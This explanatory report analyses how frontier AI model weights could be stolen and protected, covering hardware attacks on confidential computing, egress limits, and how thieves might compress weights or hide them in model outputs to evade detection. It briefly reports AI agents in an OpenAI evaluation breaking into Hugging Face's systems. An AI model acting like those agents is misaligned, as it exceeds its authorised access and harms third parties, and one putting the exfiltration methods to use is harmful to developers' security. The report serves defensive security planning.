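The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues stated that there was no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. (The LLaMA and Mistral models were leaked by people who had been given them.) The breaches that came to light in 2026 don't clearly change that finding. The attackers who breached Fireworks AI reached customers' unfinished models, but there is no sign that these were frontier models, and both Anthropic and OpenAI said that their own incidents hadn't exposed weights. Microsoft's experience is a reason to treat such statements as provisional for the first few months.

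The cases above support RAND's warning that a lack of public reports is weak evidence that no intrusions have occurred, since advanced intrusions often stay hidden for years or never become public. Of the many companies the 2009 attackers targeted, Google was the only one that both confirmed it was a victim and publicly blamed China, according to a note in the board's report. Walker says the others either hadn't discovered the attacks or hadn't wanted to disclose them. The OpenAI breach wasn't reported in the news until over a year after the whole staff had heard about it.

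How much the silence should move anyone depends on the chance *d* that a theft, if it had happened, would be public by now. If *p* is the probability one gave to a theft before considering the silence, the probability afterwards is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

As an example with invented inputs, suppose *p* is 30%. For a thief who would publish or sell the weights, *d* might be 90%, and the silence lowers the probability to about 4%. For an intelligence service that would run the model quietly on its own chips, *d* might be 20%, and the silence lowers the probability only to about 26%. The silence is therefore fairly good evidence that no frontier model has leaked into general circulation, but poor evidence that no state has a copy.

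The lack of public reports of stolen weights is still some evidence that states have not taken them. The intrusions at Google and Microsoft became public, two of them within weeks of discovery, and in the signing-key case a customer noticed the intrusion first, so the victim could not have kept it secret. The Chinese companies that US agencies accuse of distilling American models would also have little reason to send so many queries if they already had the weights. That argument applies less to China's intelligence services, which might not share what they steal with a company whose products foreigners can inspect. Public evidence also lags behind events, so if thefts usually take two years to become known, one from last spring would not be expected to have come to light yet.

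### What AI adds to an attack

*Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) gives three reasons why cyber weapons have rarely had strategic effects: attackers struggle to predict what an attack will do, to work within their own secrecy rules, and to assemble enough experts for sophisticated attacks at scale. Predicting an attack's effects matters much less to a thief, who wants to copy a file and leave everything else unchanged. If AI relieves the shortage of experts, it should therefore help thieves sooner than saboteurs.

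Claude Mythos Preview gave the clearest public sign of this. When Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, it said Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers (zero-days), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Only well-funded states used to be able to build up a large stock of zero-days, and RAND's fourth security level assumes an attacker who has one. Anyone with unrestricted use of a model like Mythos could start building such a stock.

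To get such a model, criminals can try to use prompts to bypass a commercial model's safeguards. They can also use someone else's login, as the forum members who used Mythos on the day of its announcement apparently did, or wait for an open-weight model of similar ability. Stealing the weights would be the most useful option, since the thief could remove the safeguards and no developer could close the account. If the stolen model is good at hacking, the thief could also use it to help steal the next model's weights.

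It is less clear how far real attackers have come in using AI. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies, in their own analyses, found criminals and groups associated with states using AI tools to assist their operations. That assistance could range from translating a fake email to running most of an attack.

An attack may not need a human attacker. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of the model-hosting site Hugging Face. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". RAND classifies attackers by their staff, time and budget, so an AI intruder that a lab is running on its own computers doesn't clearly fit any of its classes.

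### What AI adds to the defence

The same search for flaws also helps the software's owner, who has the source code, can search before release, and can fix what the search finds. Each fix takes that flaw away from every attacker, including any state that has been saving it for years. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to a limited group of companies for roughly this reason. After the 2009 attack, Google set up Project Zero, a team of people who look for unknown flaws in Google's own software and other companies'.

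Finding and fixing most flaws may not be enough to stop an intruder, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that the software around a weight store has 20 flaws, any of which would let an intruder advance, and that the attacker's AI model has a 50% chance of finding each one. If nobody has searched first, the attacker is practically certain to find at least one. If the defender searches first and has a 90% chance of finding and fixing each flaw, the attacker still has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding one that remains. If the defender's chance is 99%, the attacker's falls to about 10% (1 − 0.995²⁰).

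These figures assume that the two searches are independent, but similar models tend to find similar flaws. This favours whoever searches first, and a lab with a stronger model than the public has can search first. Fixing a flaw takes longer than finding it, however, because the lab has to wait for its suppliers to repair their products, test each repair and install it on thousands of machines, some of which can't stop in the middle of a training run. Meanwhile, an attacker can compare the repaired program with the old one to work out what the flaw was, and AI makes that faster too.

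AI may help defenders most by reading logs. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations analysed the huge mail-access log that revealed Storm-0558's intrusion, and that smaller ones would find it difficult. The State Department's detection rule had raised false alarms before, so catching the intrusion depended on someone investigating this alert too. AI agents could read every entry, follow up every alert, and look for old test accounts with far too many rights. They can't help if the logs weren't kept, and Microsoft still doesn't know how it lost its key because it lacks the relevant logs.

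### Whether a criminal group with such a model is still OC3

RAND labels OC3 "Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats", but says the labels are only examples and the definitions take precedence. OC3's definition describes ten professionals working for "several months". If that means five months, they do about four person-years of work, compared with a hundred for OC4. A criminal group could therefore match the labour of a state operation if its AI agents multiplied each member's output by 25.

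Labour isn't all that an OC4 operation has, though:

| What a state operation has | Whether a strong model could give it to criminals |
|---|---|
| A hundred specialists for a year | Mostly, for the hacking, if they can pay for the computing |
| A stock of zero-days | Mostly, until defenders with similar models fix the flaws |
| Patience | Partly: agents can wait, but criminals want to get paid |
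| Recruited or planted staff | Partly: a model can write the approach, but a person may have to turn up |
| Interception of communications networks | Hardly |
| Legal cover at home | No |

A group like this no longer fits in OC3 but doesn't quite fit in OC4 either, because RAND uses a single scale on which all of an attacker's abilities rise together. RAND advises readers to choose the class that fits best and adjust for the differences. A lab would therefore plan for criminals who hack like an OC4 team but bribe, burgle and intercept like an OC3 one. It could postpone most of the fourth level's defences against spies and physical intrusion, but it would need that level's digital defences now, including hardware that separates the weights from everything else.

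States will also have these models, and their specialists will presumably get more out of them than a gang would. If a shortage of experts limits the number of operations, a leading state with these models could run far more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, and it would not need to be as selective about which targets get OC5 treatment. A lab that counts on not being among a rival state's top few priorities is relying on a shortage that AI may soon end.

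## Physical access, encryption and protected hardware

AI agents can search for software flaws remotely, but someone has to be in the building to remove a drive from a server. Most of the defences described so far check requests to log in, open a file or make a copy. A thief who removes a drive makes no such request, so those checks may never run.

### What a person in the building can do

The simplest physical theft is to take a drive. The hypothetical 2 TB model fits on one drive, but storage systems usually spread a large file over many, so a single drive would normally hold only fragments. Technicians in a big data centre are constantly replacing failed drives, so a person carrying one towards the door looks like a technician doing routine work.

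A visitor could also attach a small device to a server or cable and leave it collecting data for months. If the device has its own radio, it can send the data out without using the lab's network, so the network's limits on outgoing traffic don't apply.

Inside a server, the weights pass from main memory to the AI chip over a connection called PCIe. Jain and colleagues cite an earlier attack, Hermes, in which researchers rebuilt a neural network without loss from recorded PCIe traffic alone. Weights normally cross this connection only when the service starts, so an unexplained restart is a good reason to inspect the machine before loading the weights again.

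Electronics also emit faint radio signals and draw power in patterns that depend on what they are computing. An eavesdropper measuring these patterns is much more likely to get an encryption key than a model's weights, because a key is far smaller. At a hypothetical leak rate of 1 kilobyte per second, 2 TB of weights would take about 63 years to extract, while a 32-byte key would take a fraction of a second.

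Cutting the power takes the least skill. It steals nothing, but every job on the site stops unless the backup supply holds.

### From the fence to the chip

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues takes its building rules from ICD 705, the US intelligence directive on rooms where staff handle highly classified material. Fences and controlled areas around the building are meant to help guards notice intruders before they reach the hall. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if protected material is accessible in the room, or within 15 if it is locked in approved containers.

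The walls, floor and ceiling of the hall form one continuous barrier, normally without windows. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors that stop anyone from following a colleague in. Two people with the highest personnel rating must be present at all times, and they escort everyone else, including suppliers' technicians. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned from the hall. Special power equipment stops outsiders from using the power line to detect what the machines are doing. Cables that carry traffic from the weight enclaves out of the hall run in hardened, alarmed conduit, even when the traffic is encrypted.

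Racks in the enclaves have their own shielding. Most servers also contain a small management computer that lets staff restart the machine or reinstall its software remotely. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) warns that an attacker who gets into this management layer can spread across a whole cluster, and recommends isolating it on its own network with the strictest protection. Thiergart and colleagues want chip-level sensors that detect tampering and may trigger the erasure of sensitive data. The chip should also refuse any firmware (its built-in software) that its maker hasn't signed.

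Retired drives need as much care as drives in use. Staff can overwrite a healthy drive, but a broken one may not accept commands even though a laboratory could still read it. The safe rule is to physically destroy every drive before it leaves the hall, which can mean giving up a warranty replacement because the manufacturer wants the old drive back. If everything on the drive was encrypted from the start, destroying the key removes most of the risk.

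New components can arrive already altered. Thiergart and colleagues recommend checking critical parts with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests, and testing a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. Sampling works well for detecting a bad batch but will probably miss a few targeted chips. If an attacker has altered 10 chips in a delivery of 100,000 and the lab tests 1,000 at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip is about 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰), and the test could still fail to detect the alteration. A backdoor added during manufacturing could bypass every other protection on the chip. The US government has a programme of trusted chip factories, but private companies can use it only for work under government contracts.

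### How AI data centres compare with classified sites

No widely used standard requires an AI data centre to be built like a classified site. The Foundation for American Innovation compared common security standards with the needs of a data centre that trains frontier models for a single owner, and concluded that the standards were not designed for that purpose. Outside classified settings, they rarely recommend enough protection against stray signals. They also cover checkpoints poorly. Labs and operators must therefore treat the site as an ordinary data centre or write their own rules.

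The foundation studied documents rather than buildings, so a lab may do much more than the standards require. Labs publish little about their guards, shielding or repair procedures, and an outsider can't tell how far any site falls short of ICD 705.

AI developers would find it hard to copy the government's approach in full. Thiergart argued in her 2025 talk that US security clearances take too long for the AI industry and that strict compartments between teams would reduce productivity too much. Frontier engineers also don't want to move to the desert to work beside the data centre, so her task force's draft allows offices in cities such as San Francisco to join the protected network if they meet the same building rules. The government's approach is also hard to apply at the scale of an AI campus, which has thousands of racks that need constant repair, whereas a classified site may be a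 few rooms. A rule that nobody works alone roughly doubles the labour for each repair.

### The strikes on Gulf data centres

Fences and guards do not protect data centres from drones. On 1 March 2026, in the first days of the US-Israeli war on Iran, customers of Amazon's cloud in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain began reporting failures. 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai* reported around 60 affected services. AWS first said only that "objects" had struck a data centre and caused sparks and fire. The next day it confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the Emirates, and that a strike near a third facility, in Bahrain, had damaged infrastructure there (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*).

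In a status message, AWS reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from fire suppression (W.Media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*). Two of the three zones in the Emirates were still significantly impaired on 3 March, The Nation Thailand reported. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later that month, although AWS did not confirm whether its buildings were directly damaged that time (Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026)). AWS advised customers to keep moving their work elsewhere. Reuters called the first strike the earliest known case of military action disrupting a major US technology company's data centre, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*.

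These accounts describe service interruptions, not the loss of weights or training data. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that the US military runs an unclassified version of Claude on AWS, but the military did not disclose whether the strikes affected that version.

Cloud companies divide a region into zones so that a fire or power failure in one leaves the others running. This works for accidents, which mostly happen independently in each zone, but an attacker can target several zones on the same day. A developer therefore needs a copy in another region, ideally in another country. Storing a second copy of a finished 2 TB model is cheap. A copy helps much less with a training run, because the developer also needs another huge cluster to resume from the saved checkpoint.

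A strike that knocks out a facility can also expose the data stored there. Firefighters and salvage crews have to enter, walls and alarms may be damaged, and the developer may be unable to account for every drive. If the drives are encrypted and the keys are stored elsewhere, the developer can treat missing drives as lost equipment rather than leaked data.

### How encryption of stored files works

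The system from the first section, in which a master key protects a data key, works like this when a program saves a checkpoint:

1. The program asks the key management service for a new data key. The service generates a random 256-bit key and returns it twice, once in readable form and once encrypted under the master key.
2. The program encrypts the checkpoint with the readable data key, saves the encrypted data key beside the file, and wipes the readable one from memory.
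3. Later, a program that wants the checkpoint sends the encrypted data key back to the service. The service checks whether that program's identity may ask for decryption, and records the request.
4. If the rules allow it, the service decrypts the data key inside a hardware security module and returns it. The program then decrypts the file.

What sits in storage is therefore a pair:

*C* = Enc(*data key*, *checkpoint*)  and  *W* = Enc(*master key*, *data key*)

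A thief who takes both *C* and *W* still needs the master key, which never leaves the hardware. Replacing the master key is also practical, because the service re-encrypts a 32-byte data key instead of a 28 TB checkpoint. If the developer destroys the master key, every encrypted copy that depends on it becomes unreadable, including forgotten backups. An angry administrator could destroy the key to sabotage the developer, so key services usually impose a waiting period before they delete a key.

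The list of who may request decryption matters more than the strength of the cipher. A well-run lab gives the right to request decryption to a few programs, such as the one that loads weights onto the serving machines, not to people. Staff who edit the list should have no right to decrypt, so that a thief needs both roles.

A lab can also split a key so that nobody holds all of it, which Thiergart and colleagues suggest as one way to enforce two-person approval. In the simplest version, the system picks a random number *r* of the same length as the key *K*, then gives *r* to one person and *K* XOR *r* to the other. Neither share alone reveals anything about *K*, but combining them bit by bit with a second XOR restores it.

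Some cloud providers let a developer keep the master key in its own hardware. The provider's systems must then send the developer a request each time they need a data key, so the developer has a log that the provider can't edit and can refuse further requests. But the developer can't take back a data key it has already released.

### Why a running model escapes this protection

Encryption stops a thief who takes only the stored files, but not one who can use the key or reach a running model:

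| What the thief manages to do | What the thief ends up with |
|---|---|
| Take a drive or a backup from the building | Encrypted data and no key |
| Copy a container without permission to decrypt | Encrypted data and no key |
| Take over a program that may ask for decryption | Readable weights |
| Change the key service's rules | Readable weights, after one extra step |
| Read the memory of a machine running the model | Readable weights, without asking for any key |

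The last row applies because an ordinary chip needs unencrypted weights to compute. Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, but it requires too much extra computation to serve a frontier model.

Jain and colleagues explain why the readable copy is also easy to interpret. For speed, serving software stores the weights in large, unbroken stretches of memory and reads them repeatedly in the same order. Someone with a raw memory dump can use these patterns to work out where each layer begins and what shape it has, without using the serving software.

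### Confidential computing

Confidential computing lets fewer people and programs reach this readable copy. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes its three parts. The processor encrypts a protected program's memory with keys that the machine's owner and operating system never have. It also isolates that memory so the owner's software can't alter it unnoticed. Finally, it can prove to a remote user which software it loaded, a process called attestation.

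Attestation lets a developer tie the release of a key to a particular program on a particular kind of chip:

1. As the protected program loads, the processor computes a fingerprint of it.
2. The developer's key service sends the machine a fresh random number. The processor signs the number and the fingerprint with a key that should never leave the chip.
3. The service checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer and that the fingerprint matches an approved version.
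4. Only then does it send the data key, encrypted so that only the protected program can read it.

The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old report. Nvidia has extended the scheme from the main processor to its AI chips. Each chip starts in a protected state, encrypts its traffic with the main processor and with other AI chips, and releases its session keys only after the whole chain of proofs is verified.

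It is less clear whether the AI chip's own memory is encrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says that Nvidia's H100 doesn't encrypt it but the later B100 does. Jain and colleagues (2026) say that in both generations Nvidia controls who may read this memory but leaves the contents unencrypted, because decrypting the weights for every token would be too slow. It is safer to assume that the memory is unencrypted on both, since the earlier paper could not test a B100. Either way, the memory is hard to tap because it is built into the same package as the chip rather than plugged in beside it.

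Jain and colleagues say that the protection adds roughly 10% to 20% in delay and that most models run without it for this reason. A single unprotected machine in the chain also breaks the protection, which is a problem for a developer that rents several kinds of chip from several providers.

Even a perfect protected area has to release the model's answers. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a compromised host machine could combine small, individually approved operations into a sequence that leaks the weights, and they say current products have no defence against this. In one research design, Ascend-CC, the AI chip's firmware checks that operations run in an approved order. Another option is to allow only larger blocks of code that engineers have verified as a whole, which avoids waiting for chipmakers but makes the lab's software more complicated.

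### Three cheap attacks in 2025

In autumn 2025, academic teams broke the memory encryption on Intel's and AMD's server processors in three attacks, using equipment that a hobbyist could afford. Each attack used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory. Researchers at KU Leuven and in Britain developed Battering RAM, and researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue developed WireTap. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the equipment cost across these two projects at $50 to $1,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended WireTap to newer DDR5 memory.

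| Attack | What the researchers broke | Equipment | Chipmakers' reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with older DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Out of scope; Intel offers partial protection on newer chips |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Up to $1,000 | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Out of scope; AMD plans no fix |

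SGX and TDX are Intel's brands of protected area, and SEV-SNP is AMD's. Earlier research had put the price of the equipment for this attack at around $170,000. The price has since fallen from the budget of RAND's third class of attacker to that of its first, although an amateur would still need physical access to the server.

WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the processor's deterministic memory encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext. An observer who can't read the data can still see when they repeat, and the researchers used these repeats to recover secret keys. The design is a compromise between security and capacity. Intel's earlier, stronger scheme could protect only 512 MB of memory, according to Chuang and colleagues, while the newer one handles up to a terabyte. Intel told them that no update can repair the encryption engine in existing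 chips.

The most serious result for weights comes from TEE.fail, which extracted the key that an Intel processor uses to sign its proofs. With that key, an unprotected machine could pass as a protected one. TEE.fail also passed Nvidia's check while running work without protection, by presenting a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer. A key service that relied only on these proofs would hand over the data key. TEE.fail demonstrated these attacks on blockchain systems and small AI applications, and nobody has reported such an attack on a frontier model.

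Intel (2025) responded that it had documented since 2021 that this memory encryption gives only limited protection against physical attackers, and advised customers to check a platform's physical security. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) took the same position after the third attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise rules out a fix because SEV-SNP is not meant to stop physical attacks.

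The chipmakers' answer is reasonable for a customer who trusts the building's guards, but it doesn't help a lab that wants protection from the cloud provider itself, the scenario in the dispute over Anthropic's promises. KU Leuven says that maintenance staff are one possible route to the server and that the attack leaves no trace. A lab can reduce the danger by releasing keys only to specific processors it knows are in a guarded hall. This prevents a forger from getting the keys with a machine elsewhere, but it doesn't stop a technician from tampering with an approved processor.

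The protection can also fail without physical access to the machine. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes Fabricked, a flaw in how AMD's processors set up their internal connections at start-up. The flaw, published in 2026, could let a malicious cloud host read and change protected memory and forge the proofs, with a 100% success rate.

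Confidential computing is still worth having because it stops a dishonest administrator or a hacker who controls the host from simply reading the memory. They would have to find a flaw of this kind or get into the building. But a developer shouldn't claim that the cloud provider can't read the weights on today's hardware.

### Scrambling the weights or sealing them in

CloakLM, software proposed by Jain and colleagues, is designed to make raw memory hard to interpret even if someone obtains it. It slows the PCIe traffic that an eavesdropper could record, shuffles the weights within and between layers, and scatters the pieces across the chip's memory. The serving software keeps a map of the pieces so that it can compute as usual. In tests on Llama and Qwen models, they report nearly normal speed and strong resistance to both PCIe eavesdropping and memory snooping.

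The CloakLM paper describes its goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy", which is about right. Splitting a 2 TB model into 2 MB pieces gives a million of them, with far more possible arrangements than anyone could try. But weights have statistical patterns, and a state with good mathematicians or a strong AI model might use them to put the pieces back in order. CloakLM also doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the host's operating system and can read the map of the pieces' order. Its advantage is that a lab could install it now on rented chips, including chips without confidential computing.

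A secure weight module is a tamper-resistant device similar to the sealed one that RAND sketched for its top security level. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than twenty leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank research projects. The module came eighth for importance and confidential computing fourth. Neither was among the six most cost-effective projects, which included a library of security guidance and shared plans for responding to incidents.

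That gap makes sense because the module would be hard to build. In the earlier example, each running copy of the model occupies sixteen chips, so the seal has to enclose all sixteen and the links between them while letting out a great deal of heat. The module must also either allow repairs or be cheap enough to throw away whole. Thiergart and colleagues warn that security features in chips take years to develop and that labs have to involve the chipmakers before the design is settled. A lab that wants such hardware in 2029 probably has to be negotiating for it already.

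### The December 2026 warnings about cryptography

On 2 December 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, issued a joint statement urging everyone to do the same, and British officials confirmed that an undisclosed discovery exists.

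The agencies have not named the affected systems or said what an attack would cost. The best public hint comes from Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, who said the company had been briefed. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes his advice: "Assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography." But experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they too advised businesses to switch quickly.

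RSA and elliptic curves are public-key methods, in which one key is public and a related one stays secret. They let strangers set up a private connection and let anyone check a signature. Stored files use a different kind of cipher, usually AES, in which the same secret key locks and unlocks the data. If Prince's hint is right, the effects on a weight store would look roughly like this:

| Part of the system | What it usually relies on | Likely effect |
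|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights, checkpoints and backups | AES | Probably none |
| Data keys locked under a master key | AES, occasionally RSA | Probably none, except where RSA does the locking |
| Weights and keys moving between sites | Public-key exchange, then AES | An eavesdropper could read the traffic, including old recordings |
| Logins and approvals by physical security key | Elliptic-curve signatures | An attacker could forge them |
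| Software and firmware updates | RSA or elliptic-curve signatures | An attacker could sign malicious code |
| Attestation reports | Elliptic-curve signatures | An attacker could forge them from anywhere |

Prince's remark doesn't rule out a problem with AES, so the public evidence supports only "probably". Quantum computers are a small worry here. Grover's algorithm, the best known general method, would cut the search for a 256-bit AES key from about 2²⁵⁶ steps to 2¹²⁸, which is still far too many to carry out.

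The scenario in the last row would produce the worst result of TEE.fail without requiring an interposer. An attacker who could compute a chipmaker's secret signing key from its public key could forge attestations for any machine.

Traffic between sites needs attention first, because the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. A developer can't recall those recordings, and anyone who decrypts one that includes a data key could also use the key to open any stored copy of the file it protects. Model weights recorded in 2026 may be worth little by the time anyone can read them, but users' conversations and the personal data in a training corpus stay sensitive for much longer.

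Switching to post-quantum cryptography also has risks. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the advice because the replacement methods are relatively new. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that researchers expect attacks to improve, and that being able to change methods quickly matters more than faith in any one of them. A lab can protect its connections by combining an old method with a new one, so that an eavesdropper has to break both. Signatures in software are also fairly easy to replace. The keys that a chip uses to check its firmware are much harder to replace because the manufacturer builds them into the hardware, so a lab may have to keep using those keys for as long as it runs the chips.

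## How long it takes to copy a model out, and how copying is detected

An attacker who gets past the logins, encryption and protected hardware can read the weights, but still has to copy them to a machine outside the developer's control, a step security engineers call exfiltration. Gaining access can take seconds with the right password, but exfiltration takes longer the bigger the file is, which gives the developer a chance to notice and stop it. An attacker who loses the connection halfway has very little, because a model missing half its layers can't produce sensible text.

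### The transfer-time calculation

The time a copy takes is

time = (size / shrinkage) / rate

*Size* is the size of the file, *shrinkage* is how many times smaller the thief can make it before sending it, and *rate* is the outgoing speed that the thief can actually use. That speed may be far below the connection's capacity if the thief wants to avoid attention. The hypothetical 2 TB model is 16 trillion bits, which gives these times:

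| Usable outgoing rate | Full 2 TB | Shrunk fourfold, to 500 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 46 days |

Whether copying takes long enough for the developer to stop it depends on how quickly the developer notices. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes leaks that finish before anyone can intervene, leaks that take days or weeks and give an incident team a chance to respond, and leaks so slow that the model may have lost its value by the time they finish.

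Past intrusions give a rough idea of detection times. Google apparently noticed its 2009 intruders within a couple of weeks, while Microsoft took about seven weeks to find the attackers who had guessed a test account's password. A thief copying at 100 Mbit/s would have finished long before either company noticed. A thief copying a file a quarter of the size at 1 Mbit/s would have finished at about the time Microsoft found its intruders. Only the 185-day copy would give defenders ample time to notice, and even that may be too short against the advanced intrusions that stay hidden for years.

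### Egress limits

An egress limit is a cap on how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. A device at the edge of the network counts the outgoing bytes and slows or blocks anything over the cap. If the device is separate from the computers inside, an attacker who controls those computers can't raise the cap. RAND's example for its fourth security level is a cap of 5% of the size of the weights per year. At that rate, copying the 2 TB model would take twenty years.

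Anthropic introduced what it called preliminary egress controls in May 2025, when it released its model Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 security standard. They were among more than 100 security controls, most of which followed good practice at other companies, but Anthropic described the egress controls as more specific to protecting weights. Its systems can block outgoing traffic that looks unusual. The company expected to lower the limits on outgoing traffic until a thief would struggle to finish copying the weights unnoticed, "even if an attacker has otherwise significantly compromised our systems".

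In its full report on ASL-3, Anthropic called the control experimental and a step towards networks with no outside connection, which it thought weights might eventually need. Setting the limits also forced the company to find out where its data was going, which helped it detect other problems. This knowledge is useful because a company has to know what its normal traffic looks like to choose a sensible cap or recognise odd traffic.

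The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims only that the limits make copying multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect. The limits were still among the ten main controls in the August edition, according to a security blog's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). But Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which. Anthropic's descriptions of the limits also leave out the cap itself, so an outsider can't put a rate into the formula.

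### Why a serving site has to let data out

A research network can have a very low cap on outgoing data, but a network that serves customers has to send out the model's answers. Those answers are text, which uses little bandwidth. Suppose one running copy of the model writes 10,000 tokens per second for all its users combined. At four bytes per token, it sends 40 kilobytes per second, or about a third of a megabit. If a thief replaced every answer with pieces of the weights, copying all 2 TB through this one running copy would take 579 days.

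The fleet in the first section had 6,250 running copies. A thief who controlled all of them could send out a small piece of the model from each and have the whole model in a little over two hours. A cap on outgoing data can't prevent this, because the thief would use no more than the 250 megabytes per second that customers need. The developer has to make it hard to take over many machines at once, and to check what the answers contain.

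Pictures, speech and video contain much more data than text. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that an average user receives about 30 kilobytes of text a day and that one generated picture takes up 1.5 megabytes, as much as fifty days of text. They suggest keeping the language model on separate machines from the software that produces pictures and speech, so that little more than text has to leave the machines holding its weights. They also recommend capping uploads at what customers need and compressing the answers to allow a lower cap, an idea they credit to Greenblatt (2024).

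### Spotting a copy in the traffic

Below the cap, defenders look for unusual traffic. The simplest alarms track how much each machine sends, to which addresses and at what hours. Serving machines are easier to watch than office computers because they do one job. A developer that bills by the token already knows how many tokens each machine produced, so it can estimate how many bytes should have left and investigate any difference.

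A small leak can still go unnoticed in the normal variation of one machine's traffic. Suppose the traffic from each of the 6,250 running copies typically varies by 20% from hour to hour, and a thief adds 1% to each. Nobody would notice the extra 1% on a single machine, but together the machines would leak 2 TB in about nine days. If the variations are independent, they mostly cancel out across the fleet. Total traffic then varies by only about 0.25% (20% / √6,250), so the extra 1% stands out. In reality, demand rises and falls across the whole fleet at once, so the developer should compare total traffic with total tokens billed instead of with the previous hour's traffic.

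An alarm is useful only if someone or something acts on it before the copy finishes. If copying takes 27 minutes, the network has to block the traffic automatically, and a false alarm at a serving site would then cut off paying customers. A lower cap on outbound traffic gives people time to investigate before blocking it.

Counting bytes doesn't catch a thief who hides data inside answers of normal length. Brown et al. and Rinberg et al. both studied a thief who does this by controlling serving machines and collecting the answers through customer accounts.

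### How far a thief could shrink the weights

Developers already compress models to run them more cheaply, but their compressed file has to work without repair. A thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with further training. Brown and colleagues tested how much smaller the file could get if it could be repaired this way.

Researchers compressed Qwen2-1.5B, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15. They then trained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the amount used in its original training. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%, fell from 56.5% to 54.9%. A version compressed to the same file size with a leading conventional method scored 23.5%. A model with random weights scored 25.6% after the same training, so the training was restoring knowledge that had survived compression rather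 than teaching it from scratch.

The paper calls this 16-fold compression, though 16 / 1.15 is closer to 14. The 2 TB model already uses only one byte per parameter, so it would shrink sevenfold, to about 290 GB. Copying it at 1 Mbit/s would take 27 days instead of 185, and RAND's twenty years would become just under three. A developer that sets its cap as a percentage of the weights should therefore base it on the size of the smallest version worth stealing, not the size of the stored file.

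It is much less clear that a frontier model would shrink this well. With Qwen2-7B, which is about five times larger, the score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per parameter. At 3 bits it was 65.5%, no better than with the conventional method. Qwen2-7B got only 50 million tokens of repair training, so more might have helped.

The paper's most alarming figure is a possible 160-fold compression of Llama-3-70B, to 0.1 bits per parameter. Brown and colleagues lacked the resources to fully test the compressed model's answers, so they based the figure on how closely its weights matched the originals. They measured the mismatch in absolute terms. Larger models tend to have smaller individual weights, so the mismatch could look small even if the copy were no more faithful than a smaller model's. The figure justifies running the full test on a large model, but it is too early to assume that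 thieves can achieve this compression.

### What compression does to the odds

Brown and colleagues then estimated a thief's chances against a model roughly the size of GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each. If the developer has a fixed chance *p* of detecting the theft each day and the copy takes *T* days, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)ᵀ. They set *p* at 0.1% and assumed 32-fold compression. The table works out the results for the most capable thief they considered, and adds a column for a more alert developer:

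| What the service sends | Compression | Time to copy | Thief's chance if *p* = 0.1% | Thief's chance if *p* = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | None | 6,000 days | 0.2% | Almost zero |
| Text | 32-fold | 188 days | 83% | 2% |
| Text and pictures | None | 118 days | 89% | 9% |
| Text and pictures | 32-fold | 4 days | Over 99% | 93% |

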